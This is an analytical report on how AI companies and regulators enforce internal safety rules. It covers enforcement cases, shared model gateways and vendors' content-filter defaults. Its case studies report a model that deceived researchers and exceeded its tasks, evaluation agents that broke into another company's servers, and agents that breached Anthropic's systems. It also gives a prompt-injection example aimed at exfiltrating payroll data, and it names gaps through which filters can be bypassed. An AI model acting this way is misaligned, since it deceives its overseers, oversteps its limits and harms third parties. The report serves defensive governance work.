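The same problem arises inside a company when each team decides whether its feature is "built on" a language model. Microsoft avoided most of this problem in its 2004 process by asking simple questions, such as whether the software would connect to the internet. New York could have asked employers to declare every automated hiring tool and explain why any fell outside the law. That would have meant more forms, but an inspector could have checked the doubtful cases.

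### Penalties for false claims about security

American law is stricter with companies that make false claims to the government about security. The False Claims Act lets the government recover money from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. Since October 2021, the Justice Department has used it against contractors that fail to meet the security requirements in their contracts.

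The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* describes one such settlement, from June 2026. LOGZONE, a defence contractor in Huntsville, agreed to pay $507,144 to resolve its liability for knowingly failing to meet security requirements in contracts with the Navy. According to Mayer Brown's *Alabama Defense Contractor to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act Cybersecurity* (2026), the allegations covered two contracts and ran from May 2021 to March 2025, so if they are right, the company was paid for almost four years while it fell short. Another law firm, Sidley, interprets the case as a warning to contractors that assess their own security in *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor, Signals Increased FCA Scrutiny* (2026).

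A September 2026 settlement is closer to the problem of uneven adoption. Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act* reports that Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 over allegations that one of its business units had not met the security requirements in a defence contract. Even if the rest of the company followed the rules, that didn't protect it from the claim.

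These cases differ from the New York law in two ways. The contract states that the rules apply, so the company can't decide that they don't. Employees can also start a case, because the False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and receive part of any money recovered. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the Justice Department relies mainly on these suits for its settlements, and that the department doesn't think a contractor is liable only if a data breach occurs. An engineer who knows that a security report is false may therefore have a strong reason to speak up, even if no attacker has noticed the weakness.

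This makes it more likely that somebody will report a skipped safeguard, so a penalty can be imposed before the safeguard's absence causes harm. An outside auditor who samples 25 records could easily miss a skipped safeguard that a colleague sees every day.

Cyber-related enforcement is still small in scale. Data Protection Report's *The DOJ’s Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative Lives On* (2026) reports nine settlements totalling $52 million in the 2025 financial year, less than 1 per cent of the $6.8 billion that the government recovered under the Act. A contractor that skips its security work will probably never face a case. These figures count penalties, so they can't show whether other contractors improved their security after reading about them.

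It is also the company, not the team that ignored the rule, that pays the settlement. If Honeywell's managers never discuss the settlement with the unit concerned, the unit could lose almost nothing.

### What California and the European Union require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is one of two newer laws that deal directly with the internal processes of AI developers. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover internal governance, meaning how the company makes sure its staff carry out the plan. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns about serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties.

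SB 53 turns part of a voluntary internal mandate into a legal duty, so a manager who wants to skip a promised test has to consider the law as well as a colleague's objection. But the company still writes the framework, much as it writes its own controls for a SOC 2 audit, and it can more easily get into trouble for breaking a strict promise than for making a weak one. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to promise less, or to word its promises so loosely that nobody could prove a breach.

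The European Union's AI Act requires more than SB 53 does of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce large-scale risks to society. They must also record and report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and other security threats. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Because the Act requires developers to reduce the risks, and not only to follow their own plans, a weak plan should protect them less than it would under SB 53, though this will depend largely on how much risk reduction the regulator considers enough.

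The Act sets separate requirements, on a later timetable, for AI systems in sensitive areas such as hiring. They include a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. If the people named have some authority, this is the kind of measure that worked best in the study by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly.

Enforcement has barely begun. The European Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models only from August 2026, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging inadequate safeguards. It is too early to know whether either law will change how product teams work. If a developer delayed a release because its staff had not finished a legally required test, that would be a good early sign, and much stronger evidence than a longer framework or a larger compliance department.

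## How have AI companies' own safety rules fared inside those companies?

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned a planned launch because the new model had failed the company's own safety tests. Other internal rules have fared worse. Only a handful of cases are public, mostly about the most advanced models. They show how a rule can hold or fail inside an AI company, but not how often either happens.

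### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI tests new models for alignment, meaning whether they do what their developers intend, and has a standard they should meet before release. Researchers can run the tests, but a bad result matters only if senior managers are willing to give up a launch because of it.

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). It had planned to launch the model in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, told reporters that the model had missed the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that during testing the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions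 beyond its assigned tasks.

This was a real sacrifice. The main improvement in GPT-6.1 Astra, and the feature OpenAI most wanted to sell, was supposed to be its ability to handle tasks without human help. That ability also made the test results more serious, because staying within instructions matters more when a model works alone.

Still, OpenAI gave up less than it might have. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so its customers already had something new, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to be careful. In July, its agents had broken into another company's servers during a test, so two months later it would have been hard to defend releasing a model known to overstep its tasks. In the earlier formula for when a team follows a rule, both p (the chance that somebody notices) and L (the loss if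 they do) were very high.

The rule was also easier to apply than one that 200 product teams have to follow, because it concerned one model and one launch, and everyone who had to agree knew that the rule covered it. A company could enforce this rule strictly while its ordinary product teams skip half their tests.

### Bing's test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI have a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviews powerful models under processes the companies set up in 2021. Microsoft says the two companies agreed on levels of capability that trigger a review before a model is first released or used in another product. Microsoft's Bing search team therefore had to get approval for a model that another company had built.

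In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of Bing on users in India. Fortune (2023) found signs that people there had used the chatbot months before it became notorious in February 2023 for telling a newspaper columnist that it loved him. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, described the test in a June 2024 New York Times story (reprinted in the NZ Herald). Some OpenAI employees believed the test used GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released, and Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

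Microsoft's account has changed. In early 2023, according to Semafor, the company said the Indian tests had used "earlier models", a vague term. In 2024, its spokesperson Frank Shaw said the tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He added that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports that Microsoft later confirmed testing GPT-4 in India, and that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

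If Microsoft confirmed it, Kokotajlo was right about the most important disputed fact. The rest of his account is weaker evidence, since he was repeating what others had told him and had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. Because Shaw mentioned a predecessor, it is also somewhat unclear which body should have reviewed the test. But Microsoft says the review processes date from 2021, so some procedure seems to have existed.

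The rule could have failed at two points. The Bing team may have thought that a limited trial in one country wasn't a release, just as a product team may not realise that its feature is built on a language model. That would be a poor reading of the rule, because a user in India could receive a disturbing reply either way. The other possible failure is more worrying. The board relied on Microsoft to submit the model, so it couldn't know about a test that Microsoft didn't mention. If the board then let the launch go ahead without consequences, other teams had good reason to treat its approval as optional.

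Kokotajlo also complained more broadly that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. The procedures may have been weak, or most models may have been safe enough to pass. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is a clear counterexample to his complaint, although it came more than two years after he left.

### An exemption that nobody could look up

OpenAI required an internal safety board to review new models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, described an attempt to get around this rule when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, once told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the review. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she said no.

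OpenAI has played the episode down. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with the company, but the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit origins, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told Murati. She now runs a competing AI company and may have a low opinion of her former boss, but she was testifying under oath. Her statement doesn't establish whether the model was released without a review.

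If Murati's account is right, the company handled exceptions poorly. Google keeps a central list of exceptions to its compiler checks, but Murati had only the word of the most powerful person in the company. A written exception, signed by the lawyer who granted it, would have settled the matter quickly, and an executive who wanted to skip a review would have had to find someone willing to sign.

### What Anthropic reported about itself

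Anthropic, not a former employee, disclosed the two lapses described at the beginning: the late round of capability tests and the weak tests. Both broke rules that the staff who test its models had to follow.

The late tests were clearly a breach because the rule set a deadline. Whether the India test was a breach is still unclear years later, partly because people can disagree about what counts as a release. A company with exact rules will therefore find more breaches to report than one whose rules call for "timely" and "appropriate" testing, even if the first company does better work.

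The weak tests would have been easier to miss, because somebody had to know what a good test looked like and be willing to admit that Anthropic's had fallen short. The company deserves credit that somebody did. But Anthropic chose what to publish and judged how serious the lapses were, so its disclosure is good evidence that these two lapses happened but much weaker evidence that there were no others.

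### Meta hands most reviews to software

For years, Meta required its product teams to have new features assessed for risks to privacy and to users before launch, and human reviewers did most of the assessments. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025), an NPR report based on internal documents, describes a plan to automate up to 90 per cent of them.

Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated ones. The documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

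There is a reasonable case for having software review some features. Reviewers who handle a thousand features a month can't give any of them much attention. If software takes 900, the same reviewers can spend ten times as long on each of the other 100. An immediate answer also makes the rule easier to follow, which lowers c in the earlier formula, and may bring in teams that used to avoid the process because it was slow.

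But the saving helps safety only if Meta keeps the reviewers. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that Meta's latest layoffs included employees who monitored risks to users' privacy. The software also has only the information the team gives it. Zvika Krieger, who used to direct responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and aren't rewarded for acting like them, and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises.

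This automation is very different from Google's compiler checks. The compiler checks the code itself, so a developer can't pass by describing the code generously, whereas Meta's system relies on a description written by people who want to launch. It will probably apply the rule more evenly because every team gets the same questions, but careful teams and hurried teams may still give very different answers. NPR's documents describe the plan, so they can't show whether features became riskier afterwards.

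### Systems outside the main rule

Some of the best-known failures happened in places that a release review doesn't cover.

Anthropic's safety framework mostly covers its models. A major concern is theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. The employees who run the company's sales, payroll and messaging software work under ordinary security rules. In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said no weights, source code or conversations were affected. Anthropic also accused Cathedral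 of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules for outsiders who look for flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

Some of this unevenness is deliberate and sensible. A company can't protect everything equally, and stolen weights could do far more damage than a stolen customer list. But the intrusion is weak evidence that the stronger protection works, because it tested that protection only if the agents seriously tried to get the weights. Business systems can also matter for safety, since internal messages might describe an unfixed weakness in a model or in the defences around it.

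The OpenAI incident was much more serious. A company that tests whether agents can attack computers has to isolate them from real computers, and the people running the tests have to make sure the isolation works. In July 2026, that isolation failed, and agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself and called the break-in a "warning shot". It also brought in METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, to investigate, and METR found that about 700 agents had taken part.

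No release gate could have prevented this, because the damage happened during testing. A rule requiring more tests of dangerous abilities creates more occasions for such an accident unless the rules for running tests are equally strict. It is easy to overlook that the researchers who evaluate a model must also follow safety rules, as they had to in July, because they seem to be the people who enforce them.

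OpenAI had a failure of isolation in July and a release standard that held in September. This might show uneven adoption inside one company, with strict rules for launches and looser ones for research. OpenAI might also have learned from the July failure, since it has said that stricter requirements are now slowing its releases. Two events aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and both could be true.

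California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court has yet to rule on the allegations. Much may depend on what OpenAI's employees knew beforehand, because the company would find it much harder to call the attack unforeseeable if it had ignored a warning from its own staff.

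### What happens to people who object

Several of these rules work only if someone at the company is willing to say that another team has broken them. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 is therefore relevant even to rules unrelated to their work.

On 1 October, news came out that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* gave the company's first explanation, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the allegation concerned confidential information shared with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups denying that they had mishandled anything. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) sets out both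 accounts.

OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't say what the information was. Korbak wrote that the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

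Both sides agree that contact with outsiders was at least part of the problem, but they disagree about whether it broke a clear rule and whether that rule was the real reason. Nobody outside the company can settle this without seeing the policy and the messages. If the policy plainly prohibited what the researchers sent, the company could fairly object even if the researchers meant well. If the policy was vague, employees who deal with outside evaluators now have to guess which conversations could get them fired.

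In either case, two of OpenAI's internal rules conflicted. The company had invited an outside evaluator to examine a serious failure, which requires employees to be frank, but it also required them to keep information confidential. It enforced the confidentiality rule with dismissal. In Kokotajlo's account of the India test, by contrast, nobody was punished for skipping a safety review. The cases are years apart and mostly involve different people, so they don't prove that AI companies protect secrets more strictly than they enforce safety rules. But an employee who had heard both stories might well conclude that they were more likely to be punished for saying too much than for skipping a safety review.

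There is little evidence on whether employees have become quieter. In their letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three dismissed researchers warned that communications about the dismissals had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". They had already left and have an obvious interest in the claim, though they also know the people concerned. No count of concerns raised before and after the dismissals is public. Even a count would be hard to interpret, since a fall could mean that employees were frightened or that they had less to complain about.

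OpenAI employees had also feared speaking out earlier. In June 2024, a group that included nine current and former employees signed a call for stronger protection for people who raise concerns. Kokotajlo said that several current employees had signed anonymously because they feared retaliation. At the time, OpenAI's standard exit paperwork included a promise not to criticise the company, and people who refused or broke it risked losing their shares. Kokotajlo refused to sign, with about $1.7 million at stake. For someone in his position, even a 1 per cent chance of losing the shares over a complaint is an expected loss of $17,000. OpenAI said that it had never taken shares back and would drop the clause. Its spokesperson also pointed to an anonymous hotline where employees could raise concerns.

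xAI, Musk's AI company, faces a complaint similar to those against OpenAI. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* describes a lawsuit in which an engineer alleges that xAI dismissed him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot Grok, including safety and discriminatory bias.

Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who advised the 2024 group without charge, pointed out that traditional whistleblower protections usually cover reports of illegal conduct. Most of the rules in these cases were the companies' own, so breaking them may have been legal. California's SB 53 should help by making some of these rules legally binding, but it won't protect an engineer who thinks a chatbot was tested badly and can't point to a catastrophic risk.

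### Why the cases give no failure rate

Each of these cases became public for a particular reason, so their number does not show that AI companies usually break their own rules.

| Case | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A newspaper report, which OpenAI confirmed |
| Bing's test in India | Users' complaints, then a former OpenAI employee |
| The claimed exemption at OpenAI | Testimony in a lawsuit about something else |
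| Anthropic's late and weak tests | Anthropic's own review |
| Meta's automated reviews | Internal documents that NPR obtained |
| The intrusion at Anthropic | The intruders |
| OpenAI's July incident | OpenAI's disclosure |

Newspapers don't report on a product team that tests its feature, fixes the faults and launches on time. The only clear success in the table became news because it made OpenAI give up a major launch. Failures are more likely to become public, because they can hurt people, anger employees or end up in court, but many failures probably stay hidden too. The safety board might never have heard about the chatbot test in India if the chatbot had behaved well.

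The public cases reveal little about how often AI companies break their own safety rules, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that companies make 1,000 decisions under their rules and break them in 50. If one in ten breaches becomes public, and one in 500 cases of compliance does, outsiders will hear of five failures and about two successes. Now suppose that companies break the rules in 500 of the 1,000 decisions, but only one in 100 breaches becomes public, along with one in 250 cases of compliance. Outsiders will again hear of five failures and two successes, although the failure rate is now 50 per cent instead of 5 per cent.

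The number of known failures is also an unreliable way to compare companies. OpenAI appears often here, but it also attracts more press attention than most of its competitors, many of its former employees have spoken publicly, and its executives have testified under oath at a trial. A smaller developer with worse practices and loyal staff might not appear at all. One of Anthropic's cases is known only because the company disclosed its late tests.

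The cases are also unrepresentative because, apart from Meta's, they concern frontier models, famous products or company-wide systems, where a few senior people make the decisions. Most teams subject to a company's rules do more ordinary work, such as adding a language model to a search box or an expenses form, and journalists are much less likely to write about them.

Lawsuits may reveal more, since a court can order a company to hand over internal records. California's case could show which safeguards OpenAI required for its July tests, who was supposed to apply them and whether anyone had warned that they were missing. That would give a far more detailed picture of one failure at one company, but it may not be typical, because the state chose the case after something had gone badly wrong.

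## Which lessons from software security carry over to AI safeguards?

In software security, building a rule into shared tools has worked better than asking every team to remember it. The same approach suits AI wherever a machine can check the rule. Software can easily check which model a feature calls, but it can't reliably detect dangerous medical advice from that model. Companies still need experts to judge the advice, and building the simpler rules into shared tools helps partly by leaving those experts more time.

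### What a machine can check

"Features may call only approved models" is an invariant that software can enforce by checking the model named in each request against a list. Software can also record every prompt before passing it on, and deny an agent any tool it hasn't been granted.

Suppose an agent that answers employees' questions about holiday allowance has permission to read the staff calendar but not to send email. If hidden text in a document tells it to email the payroll file to a stranger, the attempt fails whatever the model decides. A written instruction not to send email would be weaker protection, because agents, like the coding agents described earlier, don't follow such rules reliably.

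Medical advice is much harder to check. Ibuprofen for back pain is reasonable advice for most adults but bad advice for someone with kidney disease, and doctors may disagree about how many questions a health chatbot should ask before recommending it. Before releasing Copilot Health, Microsoft consulted everyday users and more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries.

Choosing a test set takes judgement too. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners struggle to define a fair output for generative AI, because the possible outputs vary so much and it is often unclear which groups they affect.

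Most rules have a part that software can check and a part that it can't:

| Rule | What software can check | What people must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Call only approved models | Whether the model is on the list | Which models belong on the list |
| Log every prompt | Whether each request has a log entry | How long to keep logs and who may read them |
| Deny an agent's tools unless granted | Whether someone granted the tool | Whether the agent should have it |
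| Test with prompts that suit the users | Whether the prompts are in the users' languages | Whether they cover the likely harms |
| Don't give harmful medical advice | Whether a filter examined the answer | Whether the advice is harmful |

The top three rules suit defaults because a central team can make the human decision once, or once per agent, and software can then apply it millions of times. For medical advice, the human decision is most of the work and differs from product to product.

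The people who make these decisions need time and authority. A reviewer with 20 minutes per feature can confirm that a test report exists but can't read 500 answers about medication. The applied scientist who was told that her findings didn't matter had the expertise but no authority to delay the launch.

Automating the part that software can check is still worthwhile. A simple check that the test prompts matched the market's language would have stopped the team that tested a product for Brazil with English prompts, though it wouldn't have shown whether the Portuguese prompts were any good.

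Software can guarantee that a content filter runs, but not that its decisions are right. Filters are easy to mistake for invariants because they run automatically. Suppose a chatbot gives a million replies, 100 of them harmful. A filter that catches 90 per cent of harmful replies and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of harmless ones will stop 90 harmful replies, miss 10, and block about 5,000 harmless ones. Those 5,000 mistakes give the product team a reason to loosen the filter, much as developers switched off Spring's protection when it broke their pages.

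### How a shared model gateway works

A gateway is an internal service that sits between a company's products and the AI models they use. A typical request goes through these steps:

1. The feature sends its prompt to the gateway and identifies itself.
2. The gateway checks that the feature is registered and that the model it wants is on the approved list. If either check fails, it refuses the request.
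3. A filter examines the prompt.
4. The gateway adds the secret key that the model's provider requires and forwards the prompt.
5. A filter examines the reply. If the model has asked to use a tool, the gateway checks whether this agent has permission.
6. The gateway records the prompt, the reply, the model version and the filters' decisions, then returns the reply to the feature.

Much of the enforcement comes from the fourth step. If only the gateway has the key, even a team that has never heard of the rule has to call models through the gateway. The company also gets a list of every feature that uses a language model, including those that teams never reported.

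The email system should refuse an agent that lacks permission, even if the tool check approved the request, because the model only outputs a request to use a tool and the product's own code usually carries out the action. The logs also create a risk because they may contain customers' secrets.

Organisations often store access keys insecurely, and a developer who finds one can go around the gateway. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026), based on cloud data from more than 1,200 organisations, found that 28 per cent of those using OpenAI's services had stored a key in an insecure place, as had 40 per cent of those using Anthropic's software tools. The report also found that more than half of organisations using AI cloud services used at least four types, so a single gateway may have a lot to cover.

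Cloud providers now sell parts of this arrangement. Amazon's Bedrock service gives companies access to many models, and a "guardrail" is a set of filters for those models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes a feature, generally available since April 2026, that lets a central administrator create a guardrail, fix its version so that individual accounts can't alter it, and attach it to the whole organisation or part of it. Bedrock applies the guardrail to every call to the models it covers.

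Teams can add their own filters. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026), Bedrock enforces these together with the company's, so a team can make its protection stricter but not looser.

Administrators can still leave gaps. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies* explains that each geographic region needs its own guardrail and that administrators can exclude particular models. They can also limit checks to text that product teams have tagged, which saves processing but again relies on each team to identify its own risks. AWS recommends checking everything if the company doesn't want to depend on teams' tags.

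### What the vendors filter by default

The large vendors have made quite different choices about what happens if a customer does nothing.

| Service | If the customer does nothing | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | Filters block violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm of medium or high severity | Any customer can block only high severity, but switching filters off needs Microsoft's approval |
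| Google's Gemini models, from 2.5 Flash on | Adjustable content filters are off | Customers can switch them on, but can't remove a few fixed filters, such as the one for child sexual abuse material |
| Amazon Bedrock | No guardrail of the customer's own applies | Customers can create guardrails and enforce them centrally |

According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, which covers the older version of its Foundry portal, only "managed customers" can apply to switch off the main filters, and Microsoft isn't accepting new ones. But any customer can switch off the filter for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The filter for malicious instructions hidden in documents is off unless the customer switches it on, although this is the kind of attack that worried the reviewers of Copilot Cowork.

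Google has some justification for leaving the extra filters off. Google's *Safety settings* cites the model's "inherent safety", meaning that the model itself should refuse most harmful requests. If it does, an added filter may mostly block harmless replies. But a separate filter can also block harmful replies when somebody gets around the model's refusals, and a team that doesn't know the filters exist won't have that protection.

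Even Microsoft's default filters have gaps. They don't apply to audio models such as Whisper, and for two of Meta's Llama models that read pictures, they check the text but not the images. A developer can also override the normal filter configuration by naming a different one in a single request. A reviewer could therefore look up a product's settings, find a strict filter, and not know that the product's requests use a looser one. A gateway could prevent this by removing the override before it forwards the request.

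Agents have a similar loophole. According to Microsoft, a guardrail assigned to an agent in Foundry's agent service replaces the guardrail on its model. If the agent's guardrail doesn't check what the agent sends to its tools, that data goes unchecked, however strict the model's settings are. Amazon's additive approach is safer for a central team that wants a minimum standard.

Microsoft Foundry lets administrators set minimum filter settings across many projects and lists each model deployment that falls short, so someone can open its settings and fix them. Administrators can exempt deployments, such as test systems or old ones that can't meet the new rule. This gives the company a record of exemptions, like the one Google has for its compiler checks. But the steps for adding an exemption don't include an end date, so a company would have to track that itself.

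Teams should test a filter instead of trusting its documentation. Microsoft's newer guide calls the setting that flags the most content "least restrictive", while the older one correctly calls it the strictest. Google's *Safety and content filters* gives the default for newer models as "off" in one place and as blocking at medium and above in another. A few test prompts would show which default applies.

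None of the three vendors appears to publish how often customers weaken their filters. The nearest evidence is Orca Security's finding that 57 per cent of organisations using Bedrock had configured no guardrails. Orca, which sells cloud security, overstates this result in its summary by saying that these organisations run agents without guardrails. Many Bedrock customers may not use its agents, and some may filter content with other software. Still, the figure suggests that many customers will not use a safeguard they have to set up themselves.

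Orca also found that 80 per cent of organisations using SageMaker, Amazon's service for building models, kept all of its default settings. These are ordinary security settings, which Orca considers insecure. If companies are equally passive about content filters, the vendor's choice of default matters a great deal. But a security setting that nobody notices is easier to leave alone than a filter that blocks customers' questions.

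### Where the comparison with security breaks down

Google's compiler checks work so well partly because a database command does the same thing each time. A language model may answer the same prompt safely one day and harmfully the next. If it gives a harmful answer to a prompt one time in 20, a team that tries the prompt ten times has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no harmful answers.

Because nobody can guarantee what an agent will write, the best approach is to put firm limits outside the model. For example, a company can guarantee that an agent without access to the payment system won't move money. These limits can prevent harmful actions, but they don't stop a model from giving harmful advice, which the company can only try to make less frequent.

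Models can also change after a team has finished its review. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum, a customer complained that a filter had begun allowing prompts it used to block, though the customer had changed nothing. Microsoft hadn't confirmed this in the post. One of the prompts was a request in Korean for recent IT news, so the change may have corrected a mistake. Either way, the customer's earlier tests no longer described the system.

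Security teams have a similar problem with outside software packages, and their solution carries over fairly well. A company can stay on one model version, test each new version before switching, and block untested versions at the gateway. Google helps by not changing the adjustable filters for model versions it has already released. But vendors eventually retire old models, and a company can't quickly collect new judgements from 250 clinicians. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners already struggle to keep documentation up to date as models change.

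How a product is used matters more in AI safety than in most secure coding. Accessing freed memory is a mistake in both a game and a banking app. But a detailed description of a stabbing may be fine in a crime novel, alarming in a children's homework helper and necessary in software for a hospital's emergency department. A single company-wide filter setting will be too strict for some products and too loose for others.

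Microsoft classifies uses as well as systems. In its account in OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the company describes restricted uses, which have specific limits, and unsupported uses, which are foreseeable but which the system wasn't designed or tested for. Microsoft also has a separate category of sensitive uses, which its central office reviews.

Security engineers offer another partial answer. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* points out that many applications follow a few common patterns and share most of their risks, so a company can build protections for each pattern. A company with 200 AI features might have one set of defaults for internal search, another for customer support and a third for writing tools. Someone would still have to notice if customers started using a writing tool for counselling, which its defaults may not cover.

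Employees can also bypass the company's tools. A developer at Google can't easily ship a product without the company's compiler, but anyone with a phone can paste a customer's complaint into a public chatbot. Orca Security cites a 2025 IBM report in which 20 per cent of organisations that had suffered a data breach blamed it at least partly on "shadow AI", or AI tools used without company approval. Those breaches cost $670,000 more on average, although companies that lose track of AI tools may have weaker security in general.

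Blocking well-known chatbots on office computers helps a little. Providing an approved tool that is just as good probably helps more, because employees then have less reason to use unapproved ones. Neither is as reliable as a compiler check. Controls on products can come closer to that reliability than controls on office work, because the release system can block a feature whose code calls an outside model directly.

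Finally, one faulty default can cause failures across a company at once. According to AWS, if an administrator enters a malformed guardrail identifier in a central policy, all Bedrock calls covered by the policy will fail. AWS advises companies to attach a new policy to a few accounts first and watch for alerts.

That reply works well for obvious failures, because 200 teams whose products have stopped working will complain within minutes. A failure that doesn't stop the products is worse, because nobody complains to the central team. For example, the shared filter might miss most threats written in Portuguese while every product still works. If each team had to build its own filter, some filters would probably catch those threats, though some teams might have no filter at all. A shared filter is usually still the better choice, but the company should test it in every language its customers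 use.

### Safeguards that fit a team's work

When a rule requires judgement, a central team can still make it easier to follow. For example, it can prompt developers to consider the rule while they are designing a feature, much as a compiler reports an error while they are still writing the code.

Farsight, a research tool that Zijie Wang and colleagues presented in 2024, does this for people writing prompts for a new AI application. It shows them news stories about related AI failures and suggests how people might use the application, whom it might affect and what harm it might do. The developer can edit these suggestions. In the researchers' user study, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using the tool. This fits the experiment described earlier, in which vivid stories helped sceptical practitioners think of more harms. Both studies measured what people noticed,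 so neither shows that the finished products were safer.

Another approach is to design the paperwork with the people who will fill it in, as researchers have done with fairness checklists and impact assessments. Deng and colleagues' review suggests why this may help. Earlier studies found that practitioners rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work, but a 2024 study by Michael Madaio and colleagues found that data scientists and product managers rewrote the items and built them into tools they already used. In another study, practitioners said Google's *People + AI Guidebook* helped them notice risks to customers that they had overlooked.

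This is encouraging, but practitioners who bother to adapt a checklist probably care more than most. Adaptation also lets a hurried team delete the hardest question. A sensible compromise is for the central team to set a few questions that everyone must answer and let teams rewrite the rest.

After studying LVMH, Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose a similar division, in which all units share minimum standards, central experts advise them, and each unit decides how to apply the standards. They developed the proposal from one company's problems and haven't shown that it solves them. But it fits the evidence from security better than a single detailed rule for everyone or complete freedom for each unit.

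### Three rules for 200 teams

The example of 200 teams, each with one AI feature, shows how a company might divide the work. Suppose it has three rules:

- Features may call only approved models, and the company must log every prompt.
- Every feature needs a test for harmful output before its yearly major release.
- A qualified expert must review any feature that gives medical, legal or financial advice.

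The first rule works well as a default because software can check all of it. The company needs 3,000 hours to build a gateway and 1,500 hours a year to run it. Each team needs 10 hours to connect its feature. These figures and the ones below are invented, but a company could replace them with its own.

A gate works well for the second rule. The release software can check that a team has run the required test in the right languages and recorded a failure rate below the agreed limit. It can't write good prompts for 200 different products, so each team spends 40 hours on testing. The central team spends 600 hours building the gate and a shared collection of prompts, and another 100 hours handling requests for exceptions.

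The third rule requires expert review of some features. Every team spends 15 minutes answering questions about what its feature does, and 20 teams turn out to need a review. Each review takes 60 hours of the experts' time and 20 hours of the team's. The experts also spend two hours checking each of 20 features picked at random from the other 180, in case a team answered wrongly.

| Rule | Method | Central staff and experts, first year | Product teams, first year |
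|---|---|---|---|
| Approved models and logs | Default | 4,500 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Test for harmful output | Gate | 700 hours | 8,000 hours |
| Review of risky advice | Experts | 1,240 hours | 450 hours |
| Total | | 6,440 hours | 10,450 hours |

If a full-time employee works 1,700 hours a year, the company needs about four people centrally. An ordinary product team spends about 50 hours, and a team whose feature needs expert review spends about 70.

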